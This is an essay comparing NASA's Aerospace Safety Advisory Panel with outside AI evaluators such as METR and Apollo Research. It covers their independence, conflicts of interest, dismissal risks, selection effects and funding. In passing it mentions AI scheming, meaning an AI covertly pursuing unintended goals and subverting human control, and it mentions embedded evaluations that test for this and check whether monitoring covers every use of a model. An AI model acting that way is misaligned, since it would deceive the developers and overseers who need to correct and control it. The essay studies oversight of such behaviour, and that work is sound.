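# Independence and conflicts of interest among outside reviewers of spaceflight and AI

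## The two kinds of reviewer and what independence means

Organisations that run dangerous programmes often ask people outside their management to check their safety work. These outside reviewers may sit on a standing committee or work for a charity, a company or a government laboratory. Human spaceflight and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both use them, but under very different arrangements. In US spaceflight, the head of the space agency appoints the panel that reviews the agency. In AI, the company that builds the models (the developer) usually chooses its assessors, decides what they may see and sometimes pays them. An honest review is possible under either arrangement, but not guaranteed.

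### NASA's panel

Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (the Panel) after a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. According to NASA's account of the founding act, the Panel reviews and reports on the safety studies and operations plans "that are referred to it". It advises the agency's head, the Administrator, on the hazards of proposed operations and the adequacy of safety standards, and takes on other duties at the Administrator's request. These duties do not include stopping a flight, so the Administrator can proceed despite the Panel's warnings. But the Panel reports to Congress as well as to NASA, so Congress can learn of warnings that the Administrator ignores.

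### The AI evaluators

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. Evaluators come in four main types.

The best-known nonprofit is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund most of its work. It has taken no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

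Apollo Research is a firm that specializes in studying scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In January 2026 it left the sponsor that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay a market rate. It is also building a tool for monitoring AI agents.

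Large consultancies are newer to this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such capacity over five years, which is a different scale of business from a research nonprofit's.

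Governments also run their own institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of such bodies, which the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) traces to November 2024. The types are not entirely separate, because the UK institute is among METR's funders.

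Readers can infer little about what an evaluator examined from its type. In much outside testing, the evaluator sends the model questions or tasks through an interface and scores the replies. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Some evaluators get more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally.

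An embedded evaluator goes further and works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Several developers pledged in September 2026 to admit such people, and by 16 November OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts. One of them is Apollo Research, which is placing six people there for four months under scoped rules of access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine:

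- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control
- whether tests can draw such behaviour out
- whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

The argument for placing reviewers inside the company is that testing the finished model comes too late and covers too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that much of the risk lies in the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo Research is in the business of embedded evaluation, so it has a stake in the argument. The argument still seems sound, because outsiders can't find out whether anyone reads the monitoring alarms by sending prompts through an interface.

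Some outside work isn't review. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, describes three functions for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's tests, probe the model with their own methods, or supplement the developer's staff where it lacks skills or people. A biologist who helps a company design its internal tests is supplementing its staff, so her name in a safety report doesn't show that anyone checked the company's conclusions.

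### Independence, and what it is not

Independence is the freedom to choose what to examine, reach a conclusion and report it without being controlled by the body under review. It comes in degrees, and a reviewer can have one of these freedoms without the others. Independence differs from expertise (understanding the evidence), access (seeing it) and authority (being able to make somebody act on it).

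An academic who tests a public chatbot and publishes whatever she finds is about as independent as a reviewer can be, but she sees almost nothing that isn't public. The Panel can see plans that the public cannot, but it has no authority. Governments can give themselves authority by legislating, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough people who understand the models.

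Reviewers with deep access but without full freedom to report are the most likely to mislead readers, because deep access looks impressive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a great deal of internal evidence about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had kept the right to disclose that they had happened and whether they mattered.

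People in the field define independence differently. The Frontier Model Forum stresses methodological independence, where assessors use methods they chose themselves, and allows that a developer's own staff could do such open-ended testing if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed a stricter list, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It requires that the developer not own or govern the evaluator, that the two have no other significant business together, that no payment depend on the findings, and that the evaluator keep full editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also treats independence as a separate need from expertise, and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. Methodological independence alone is too weak for anyone judging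 a published report, because the developer could still decide whether to release the results even if the assessor chose every method.

### Four ways judgment bends

A conflict of interest is a financial, career, personal or institutional stake that could bias a reviewer's judgment. The conflict exists even if it never changes a finding.

Money is the obvious source of conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose collapses exposed failed audits, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a paid evaluator has few potential clients and losing any one would hurt its business. Apollo Research refuses work where the fee depends on the outcome. This removes the most direct financial incentive to favor a client, but evaluators still want to keep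 their clients.

Reviewers who receive no fee can still be influenced by the hope of future work or employment. An evaluator's staff may see the developer as their next employer, and a retired engineer on a space panel may hope to consult for a contractor. Large consultancies can have a similar incentive. Accenture, for example, also helps companies and governments deploy AI, which gives it reason to stay on good terms with the firms that make the models, whatever it earns from evaluating them.

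Familiarity is a less visible threat to independence. Reviewers who trained or worked with the people they review tend to share their assumptions and give them the benefit of the doubt. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies, and notes that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judging models. They have a point, but it makes choosing reviewers difficult, because people often gain their expertise by working with those they would later review.

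Fear of losing access also puts pressure on reviewers. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill to gain access. METR has been unusually frank in acknowledging that the need for strong working relationships influenced its early 2026 exercise, both in the design of the process and in smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim one can't defend is normal good practice. But METR takes no money from these companies and still felt this pressure, so refusing payment does not remove it.

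Actual bias differs from the appearance of bias. As an example of the appearance, Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended, and Curi reports no evidence that the marriage altered any finding. Still, outsiders cannot inspect an investigator's motives, so they judge by the ties they can see, and a sound report may fail to persuade them. Actual bias without a visible tie is harder to catch. Nobody reading METR's report could have spotted the missing unflattering claims if METR had not mentioned them.

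### Statute and contract

NASA's Panel is a public body that reviews a public agency under a statute, while an AI evaluator usually reviews a private company under a contract. Anyone can read the Panel's statutory duties, and only Congress can change them. Brundage and colleagues found that these evaluation contracts are written case by case and the public rarely sees their terms, while developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A company can also decline to sign another contract.

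This distinction does not rank the two kinds of reviewer. A contract can allow broad access. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The wording of the 1968 act, by contrast, limits the Panel's freedom to choose what to examine, because it has the Panel review what others refer to it. Some cases also don't fit the pattern, such as a government institute testing a company's model, where a public body reviews a private one. Brundage and colleagues favour a mixture in which private organisations do most of the auditing, while governments set the minimum requirements and penalise bad work. Their reasons include government's shortage of specialists and a wish not to concentrate oversight of AI in a single institution.

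### Evaluation and audit

The terms for these reviews imply different levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For example, a developer might promise to withhold any model that exceeds a certain score on a test of hacking skill. An evaluation would measure the model's score, and an auditor would check whether the developer ran the test properly and kept the promise.

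An audit needs standards to check against, and many of those for AI are missing. Anthropic conceded in September 2026 that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Where laws and industry standards are limited, auditors often judge a developer against its own safety policy, so a company that promised little can pass easily.

METR ran into this confusion early. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a note of 30 May 2024, Beth Barnes wrote that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, which forbid a reviewer to reveal specified information. METR had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results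 to affect a release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not train the model further and never had the final version.

By January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were counting METR's later review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, a small case of the appearance problem, though the paper lists their affiliation. At the lower levels an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Only at the highest level, which the paper says is not yet feasible, could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Financial auditors call the resulting misunderstanding the expectations gap: the public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud, but the auditor has agreed to much less.

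Anyone who organises a review, of a spacecraft or of a model, has seven decisions to take:

1. Who appoints the reviewers, and who can dismiss them?
2. Who pays?
3. Which personal and business ties disqualify a reviewer?
4. What evidence can the reviewers see?
5. What must they keep confidential?
6. Who controls the published report?
7. What law or outside body makes the terms binding?

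## Choosing the reviewers and protecting them from dismissal

Whoever appoints reviewers can pick people likely to agree with them, and whoever can dismiss reviewers can punish unwelcome findings. NASA's Administrator holds both powers over the Panel, within limits Congress set by law. In AI, the developer usually holds both powers, and any limits depend on what the evaluator negotiated.

### The Panel's statute and charter

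Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, the NASA Administrator appoints up to nine members for six-year terms. No more than four may be NASA officers or employees, so outsiders hold the majority on a full Panel. But an Administrator could lawfully fill only seven seats and give four of them to NASA staff, who would then hold the majority. In practice, few NASA employees had served in the years before 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the official inquiry into the loss of a space shuttle that February.

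Two other rules give members some distance from the Administrator who appointed them. Members choose their own chair, and their six-year terms are longer than a president's, so many of them will serve under an Administrator who did not pick them. But the statute has no rule on removing members, and American courts generally treat the power to appoint as including the power to remove, unless Congress has said otherwise. Members therefore have little protection from dismissal before their terms end.

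The Panel is also a federal advisory committee, a group that advises a US agency under a law governing its charter, meetings and records. NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* sets out the daily arrangements, most of which favour the agency. The Administrator appoints a full-time NASA civil servant as the Panel's executive director, who calls, attends and adjourns every meeting and approves every agenda. Every federal advisory committee has a similar official, so NASA did not create the post to restrain the Panel. Still, a hostile executive director could keep a subject off the agenda or fail to call a meeting. NASA headquarters also supplies the Panel's staff and money.

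The Panel's charter lapses two years after filing unless the Administrator renews it, and he can end it sooner. Only Congress can abolish the Panel itself, because it is a "nondiscretionary" committee, one required by statute. But a federal advisory committee may not act without a charter on file, so an Administrator who let the charter lapse would leave the Panel in existence but unable to work. Congress would probably notice, because the Panel must report to it every year.

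That annual report is probably the members' best protection, although it protects what they say more than it protects them from dismissal. Under the charter, the Panel must also report urgent findings immediately, and its records are open to the public under freedom of information law. NASA may set up working groups to gather facts, but these must report to the Panel and may not advise the agency directly, so managers cannot bypass the members by turning to a friendlier subgroup.

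Outside members also have careers elsewhere, so dismissal harms them less than it would harm a NASA engineer. Juan Meza, a mathematician who has sat on several federal committees, describes this difference in *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026). One of his committees advised the Department of Energy against a large investment in supercomputers that the department's leaders wanted. He recalled "a lot of pressure" and said the members might have decided otherwise if their jobs had been at risk. The department reluctantly followed the advice. Meza is recalling a single decision, but his account suggests that agencies can protect reviewers at no cost by appointing people who do not need the position.

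### A new charter empties five seats

An agency can remove reviewers without accusing them of anything. In April 2001, NASA adopted a new charter for its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel that required the membership to rotate. Soon afterwards, NASA asked five of the nine members and two consultants to step down, according to the panel's annual report for that year.

The removals became a scandal two years later, after the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Two days after the accident, the New York Times reported that NASA had removed the members after the Panel warned that the shuttles faced safety trouble unless the agency's budget rose. Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa* reports that some of those removed believed NASA was trying to suppress their criticism, and that a retired admiral, Bernard Kauderer, quit the Panel in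 anger. NASA conceded that it had forced people out, but said it had wanted younger and more skilled members. Government Executive's *NASA denies allegations surrounding dismissal of safety advisers* (2003) reports that the Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, said he was surprised by the allegation.

The dates make the accusation hard to settle. Press accounts date the removals to 2002, but according to the Panel's own report they began in 2001, when O'Keefe's predecessor ran NASA for most of the year. Richard Blomberg, the Panel's chair until March 2002, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Richard Blomberg* that the same report contained the "strongest safety concern" the Panel had voiced in his 15 years with it, which was that managers were planning the shuttle's future over too short a horizon. If NASA began asking people to leave in spring 2001, that warning cannot have provoked the removals,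 though earlier criticism might have.

A rotation rule can bring in new reviewers or remove critics, and outsiders cannot tell which is happening. Whoever drafts the rules for a review can avoid this ambiguity by applying a new term limit only to members appointed after its adoption, so that no sitting member loses a seat because of a rule the reviewed organisation wrote during her term.

### Columbia and the mass resignation

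The Columbia board's report, published in August 2003, concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* and Flight International reported that the board had criticised the Panel for lacking influence. The board's chapter on organisational causes criticises the Panel less directly, noting that full-time NASA employees generally staffed it and that it "technically remains an independent oversight body".

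The chapter's evidence about the Panel's judgment is more damaging. In 1996, as NASA was handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, the Panel reviewed the change and concluded that streamlining the programme had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that these "passing grades proved temporary". In 1999, after several close calls, NASA chartered a separate group, the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, which warned that cost-cutting was eroding risk management and that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough.

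A team that NASA assembled for a single job delivered a harsher verdict than the Panel, which Congress had created to be independent. The comparison is a little unfair because the Panel examined the new contract as it was starting, but it suggests that a standing body is not always tougher than a commissioned one.

Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee said the Panel had failed to spot the danger signs and that NASA should reconstitute it. But the Panel's chair, Shirley McCarty, said it had pressed for a way for crews to escape and for a safety officer who did not report to the flight's managers, and that NASA had not been receptive. Another Panel member, Art Zygielbaum, complained that NASA was now neglecting safety flaws in the space station just as it had ignored the problems behind the accident, according to a Houston Chronicle report that NASA Watch excerpted.

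The senators and the members may both have been right, since a panel can miss one hazard and be ignored about another. Better appointments might have produced sharper reviewers, but they would not have made managers listen. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described shuttle managers who could no longer accept criticism and who rejected the advice of many outside boards. Its main remedy was therefore a new engineering authority within NASA, separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, with the sole power to waive technical standards.

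On 22 September 2003 all nine members and both consultants resigned. McCarty wrote in the covering letter, which SpaceNews published, that this would give O'Keefe and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission". She told the New York Times, "One wants to get out of the way when you're in the way." Resignation is about the only sanction an adviser has. The resignations drew public attention and obliged NASA to respond, but they also let O'Keefe choose an entire panel at once, which staggered terms would normally prevent.

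He named the replacements eight weeks later. NASA (2003) stressed that none was a current or former NASA employee or contractor. They came mainly from the armed forces, industry and universities, and included the safety chiefs of DuPont, Alcoa and Delta Airlines. NASA also revoked procedures that had accumulated around the Panel and invited it to develop its own agenda.

The break with the past was incomplete. One of the new members, Walter Cantrell, had sat on the old Panel. Another, the engineering professor Augustine Esogbue, had done research with NASA funding, according to his biography in the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report for 2004* (2004). A research grant doesn't necessarily make someone a contractor, so NASA's statement may have been accurate, but it didn't rule out past financial ties to the agency.

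NASA had chosen members with fewer past ties, but the new charter created a more serious dependence. It cut terms to two years, which the Administrator could renew up to a total of six. NASA said this would stagger terms and bring in fresh views, but it also meant that a member who wanted to stay needed the Administrator's approval every two years. The charter also had the Panel report only to the Administrator. The current charter has restored six-year terms.

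After the Columbia accident, Congress required the Panel to report every year to Congress as well as to the Administrator, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* page. The law, in wording from the end of 2005, told the Panel to evaluate NASA's safety culture and its compliance with the Columbia board's recommendations. Congress had heard from the Panel before, as when Blomberg testified. But an Administrator, who can rewrite a charter by himself, cannot repeal the statute that requires the report.

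### The committee cuts of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. Over the following year his administration ended more than 100 advisory committees at science agencies, according to a *Nature* analysis republished in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (2026). Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board* gives the number as 152.

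NASA lost 6 of its 11 committees. Its committees met only 10 times in 2025, down from a yearly average of 35 over the previous decade. Five of the closed committees had advised divisions of NASA's science directorate. In March 2026, NASA also began winding down the science committee above them. The Administrator, Jared Isaacman, sent its members letters saying that the committee structure was "being adjusted" and that their role would end.

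The White House called the committees it ended redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. NASA said it had merged several committees into one as part of a restructuring, and its head of science said the agency still got advice from many sources, including the National Academies. Some researchers agree that committees can outlive their purpose. But astrophysicist Kelly Holley-Bockelmann told Riddle that her committee had worried about whether NASA was keeping its commitments to foreign partners on a planned gravitational-wave telescope. The committee never pressed NASA on this because it was closed.

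The Panel survived, most likely because Congress had put it in a statute. An agency can close a committee that it set up for its own convenience, but closing the Panel would require a change in the law. That protects the institution better than it protects a working review, as other bodies found:

- The leaders of the National Institutes of Health left in place a management review board that Congress had mandated, but did not convene it in 2025 while they reorganised the agency.
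- The administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. The White House cited constitutional questions about how the members got their seats.
- The Department of Homeland Security dismissed members across many committees and then left about a dozen with nobody on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*.
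- The health secretary fired all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, alleging conflicts of interest, and appointed replacements closer to his own views.

The Panel's statute does not clearly rule out any of these methods. It sets no minimum number of members, no deadline for filling an empty seat and no fixed number of meetings. Someone checking whether a reviewer of this kind still works should therefore count its filled seats, meetings and published reports rather than rely on its legal existence.

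Public law lets outsiders challenge the choice of reviewers in court, a protection that private contracts generally lack. Scientific American reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked the new vaccine committee in March 2026, ruling that the appointments probably broke a legal requirement for a fair balance of expertise and views. Two advocacy groups also won a case against the Department of Energy, whose secretary had picked five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report in private, outside the rules for advisory committees. Both remedies came late. The climate report was already out, and the health department responded to the vaccine ruling by revising that committee's charter.

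### The Panel and Artemis IV

A few months after those letters, the Panel criticised one of Isaacman's main goals, which is to return astronauts to the Moon before Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands there. NASA plans to do this in 2028 with the Artemis IV mission. On 22 October 2026, the Panel announced that it would formally recommend re-examining the mission's objectives and possibly the design of the whole system (Smith, 2026, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*).

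It objected that the landers are new designs that must refuel in space from an orbiting depot, and that nobody has yet built such a depot or demonstrated the transfer of supercold propellants. It also cited the steep slopes, low sun and extreme temperatures at the landing site near the Moon's south pole. Finally, it objected that NASA requires only one landing without a crew, followed by an engine restart, and does not require the lander to show that it can take off and return to lunar orbit, as it would have to do to get the astronauts home.

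Charlie Precourt, a member and former NASA astronaut, presented most of this. The standard that NASA advertised in 2003 would have excluded him. His past employment may have made him sympathetic to the agency, but he also learned from it what questions to ask, and he still asked them.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building one of the landers, disputed the number of launches needed to fuel it. Precourt said the Panel had been told 22, and Musk said six to eight. The disagreement doesn't change the fact that the lift-off is untested, but it shows how heavily an advisory panel relies on what other people tell it.

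This is good evidence that reviewers whom the agency head appoints can oppose him in public, even after he has closed other committees. It can't show how often members soften a finding or leave one out. The Panel also praised Isaacman for many of his changes, especially for turning the previous mission, Artemis III, into a rehearsal in Earth orbit. The praise may be sincere, since the change reduced the risks that the Panel worries about, but it may also be tact. Isaacman remains free to reject the recommendation.

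### When the developer makes the choices

Congress, the Administrator and the Panel each make some of the choices that shape a spaceflight review. An AI developer that commissions an evaluation can make nearly all of those choices itself. Government AI institutes fall between these two cases.

| Choice | NASA's Panel | Evaluator hired or invited by a developer | Government AI institute |
|---|---|---|---|
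| Reviewers | The Administrator appoints them | The developer selects the organisation, which usually selects its staff | The government hires them |
| Subject | NASA refers plans, and the Panel also advises on hazards generally | The two sides negotiate it, and the developer controls access | The institute proposes tests within the access it obtains |
| Date | About four meetings a year | The developer can largely decide | Often before a release, when the developer provides the model |
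| Ending | The Administrator can end the charter, but only Congress can abolish the Panel | The agreement expires or the developer declines another | The government can close or redirect the institute |

A developer rarely needs to dismiss an evaluator because it can let the agreement run out. Apollo Research's first placement inside OpenAI, for instance, lasts four months. If OpenAI did not invite the team back, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the pilot had served its purpose or someone had disliked the findings. NASA's rotation rule left the same doubt in 2001, but NASA at least had to change a charter and ask named people to leave.

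Developers have good reasons to want to choose their own reviewers, but this freedom also lets a company choose a review that it expects to pass. Developers know which skills a test requires, and they must trust the people who will see their secrets. A company could fairly refuse an evaluator that also advises its competitor. Letting developers choose is also quick, which matters when models change every few months.

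### How honest reviews add up to a false picture

Suppose a company has ten safety practices that an outsider could examine, five sound and five flawed. Its managers judge four out of five of each kind correctly. They commission reviews only of the practices they believe are sound, which are four sound ones and one flawed one. This leaves five practices unexamined, four of them flawed. A reviewer who never makes a mistake will pass four of the five practices reviewed, so the public sees a pass rate of 80 per cent at a company where half of the practices are flawed.

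Every report in this example is true, but readers go wrong when they treat the examined practices as a fair sample of the rest. A more honest reviewer would not prevent this mistake. It is a selection effect, meaning that the way the cases were chosen distorts the conclusions people draw from them.

Companies can also choose whether to be reviewed. Four developers let METR examine their most capable internal models in early 2026. They may have been more confident than the companies that did not take part, or more willing to accept the inconvenience. Either way, METR's findings about them are a poor guide to other companies.

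A company can also select among evaluators. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. A developer that could get results from all three privately and publish only the cleanest would more than double its chance of a clean report. Real evaluators use similar methods and so tend to miss the same things, which would shrink this advantage. But a developer could also identify the most lenient evaluator from their earlier reports, without a trial run.

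Over time this pressure could change the field even if every evaluator keeps reporting what it believes. If developers return to the evaluators they are comfortable with, those organisations grow and stricter ones run short of access.

The developer can also influence a review by choosing when it happens. An early test may cover a version that the company later changes, as happened when METR tested GPT-4. A test just before release may leave no time to act on the result. The Panel, by contrast, meets every quarter, whether or not NASA is ready.

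It is hard to say how far developers exploit these openings, because the reviews they decide against leave few traces. Selection can also have the opposite effect, making commissioned reviews look worse than average, because an organisation that suspects a problem may commission a review to find it. NASA did something like this in 1999, when close calls led it to charter the team that criticised its safety organisation. So it matters why the organisation wanted the review, as well as who paid for it. Outsiders called in after an incident have a problem to find, but a company that calls them in shortly before a launch may only want reassurance.

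### Government testers

Officials decide who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a developer cannot choose a lenient examiner or dismiss a tester. But the institutes have had to obtain most of their access through voluntary cooperation. A developer may still influence which model they examine, how early they get it, and what information comes with it. The institutes have little recourse when a company offers less than they need.

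These testers also depend on their own governments. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. An administration can quickly get rid of experts it no longer wants, as it did with the American advisory committees. A government that hopes its AI industry will win a race has its own reason to prefer good news, as does a NASA Administrator who has promised a landing by a certain date.

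### Taking some of the choices away from the developer

The simplest way to keep a developer from choosing when it is reviewed, and on what, is to fix the trigger for reviews in advance. A developer might commit to an outside review of every model above a stated level of capability, or of its safeguards every quarter. A missing review would then be visible, whereas today it usually means only that nobody commissioned one. The weak point is the definition of the trigger, because a company that measures capability itself can decide that a model falls just below the line. The evaluator should therefore see how the company reached that result.

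Letting the evaluator choose what to review from a full list of models and practices would help prevent a biased selection. In the example of the ten practices, half of which are flawed, a reviewer who drew five at random would on average find the correct proportion of flaws. This depends on the list being complete, and a developer may leave off whatever it doesn't want examined. Publishing the list, or at least how much of it the reviewer covered, would let readers judge how widely the findings apply.

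Protection against dismissal depends mostly on how the agreement is written. The agreement can run for a fixed period that covers several reviews and allow early termination only for stated causes, such as a breach of security. It can also require the developer to send its reasons for ending the agreement early, in writing, to someone outside the company. Congress fills that role for the Panel, but imperfectly, since members can lose their seats without any stated cause. For an AI evaluator, a regulator or an industry body could fill it. The recipient may not be able to reverse the decision, but the developer would find it harder to pass off a dismissal as an ordinary expiry.

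Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer is more difficult. An outside body could keep a roster of qualified teams and assign one to each review, so that no developer could pick the most lenient team and no evaluator would depend on the company it had just examined for its next job. The body would need enough expertise to match teams to tasks. Developers would need a right to object on security grounds, with limits so that they could not reject every strict team. There are so few qualified evaluators that the only team able to do the work might have been the company's contractor the year before.

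## Paying for the review

Even if an outside body assigned evaluators to developers, someone would still have to pay them. An organisation that pays its reviewers can in turn influence them, even if it no longer chooses them, because it can stop paying. Outside reviewers of spaceflight and AI get their money from four sources: the budget of the agency under review, fees from the company under review, donations, and government contracts. A fifth source, pooled funding, is still mostly a proposal in AI. Under this arrangement, a body that the reviewed company does not control would collect money from several sources and pay the reviewers.

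| Source of money | Example | Who can cut it off | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency budget | NASA's Panel | The agency under review | The agency leaves the reviewers short of staff or travel money |
| Company fee | Apollo Research, Accenture | The company under review | The reviewer softens findings to win the next contract |
| Donations | METR | The donors | There is too little money, or donors have a stake of their own |
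| Government contract | METR's work for the European AI Office | The government that signed it | Officials lose interest or want a particular answer |
| Pooled fund | Proposed for AI | Whoever governs the fund | The contributors control it together |

### The Panel's small budget

NASA's charter for the Panel estimates its cost at $700,000 a year, all paid by NASA Headquarters. This pays for up to two full-time staff, technical report writing, travel and meeting arrangements. One of the staff is the executive director, the NASA employee who approves the Panel's agendas.

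Members from outside government earn a daily rate for Panel business, and members who already work for the government get nothing extra. The charter caps the rate at the daily equivalent of the top rate on a senior federal pay scale, which is less than $1,000. A member who worked 30 days a year would earn under $30,000 plus travel expenses. Few retired executives or salaried professors would change a finding to protect that sum.

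So the money gives NASA little influence over individual members but more over the Panel as a whole. An Administrator who disliked the Panel's reports could reduce its travel or leave a staff post empty without dismissing anybody. Outsiders can look for this by comparing what NASA spends on the Panel with the charter's estimate, since federal agencies must report the yearly cost of each advisory committee and the government publishes the figures.

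The budget also limits how deeply the Panel can investigate. Two staff can organise visits and write up findings, but they can't repeat NASA's engineering analysis.

### The Columbia investigators on NASA's payroll

NASA also paid some members of the board that investigated the Columbia accident. The Orlando Sentinel reported in May 2003 that NASA had put the board's civilian members from outside government on its payroll, and that this let the board meet in private. The law on federal advisory committees requires open meetings and public records, but it exempts any group made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The other members already worked for the armed forces or federal agencies, so hiring the outsiders exempted the whole board.

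The board held public hearings and regular press conferences anyway. It also interviewed many witnesses in private and promised them confidentiality. Its chair, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, defended this as the way to get candid answers, and he was probably right. But the law already allows a committee to close particular sessions for stated reasons, so the private interviews did not require exempting the board's other work.

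NASA paid the board's outside members, but the board still criticized the agency's culture. Those members held temporary posts, had careers elsewhere and could not expect to be reappointed. Putting them on the payroll also took away the public's legal right to watch the deliberations. By contrast, most of the Panel's members serve as special government employees, part-time appointees who don't count as permanent staff, so the rules on open meetings still cover the Panel. Anyone drafting terms for a public review should check which legal duties depend on the reviewers' employment status, because a payroll decision can remove those duties without any announcement.

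### Living on donations

METR refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative run by the conference organiser TED), foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, the EU's AI regulator.

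METR's rule on employees' gifts used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The present ban is much easier to defend, because the old rule could in principle have let people working for the companies that METR assesses supply almost half its budget.

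Fundraising also limited how many researchers METR could hire as the industry's pay soared, Barnes explained. METR has to compete with AI companies for people who can follow the companies' increasingly complicated safety arguments. An evaluator with too few experts may be free to publish but still miss a flaw. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for the whole field "unpredictable and insufficient".

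Donors can also stop giving, so a large donor has much the same hold over a charity as a large client has over a firm. METR's long list of supporters reduces that risk, though a list of names doesn't show how much each one gives. An evaluator with ten equal donors is freer than one with ten donors, one of whom supplies 91 per cent of its budget. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, adds that billionaires who fund evaluators through charities also invest in AI companies. Curi reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has financed much AI safety work.

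### Counting the free computing

METR accepts free model use in the form of tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for their models, and uses them for its evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic also supplied equipment and workspace for METR's team inside the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR discloses the tokens, and Barnes listed free model access among the incentives to which METR was "definitely not immune".

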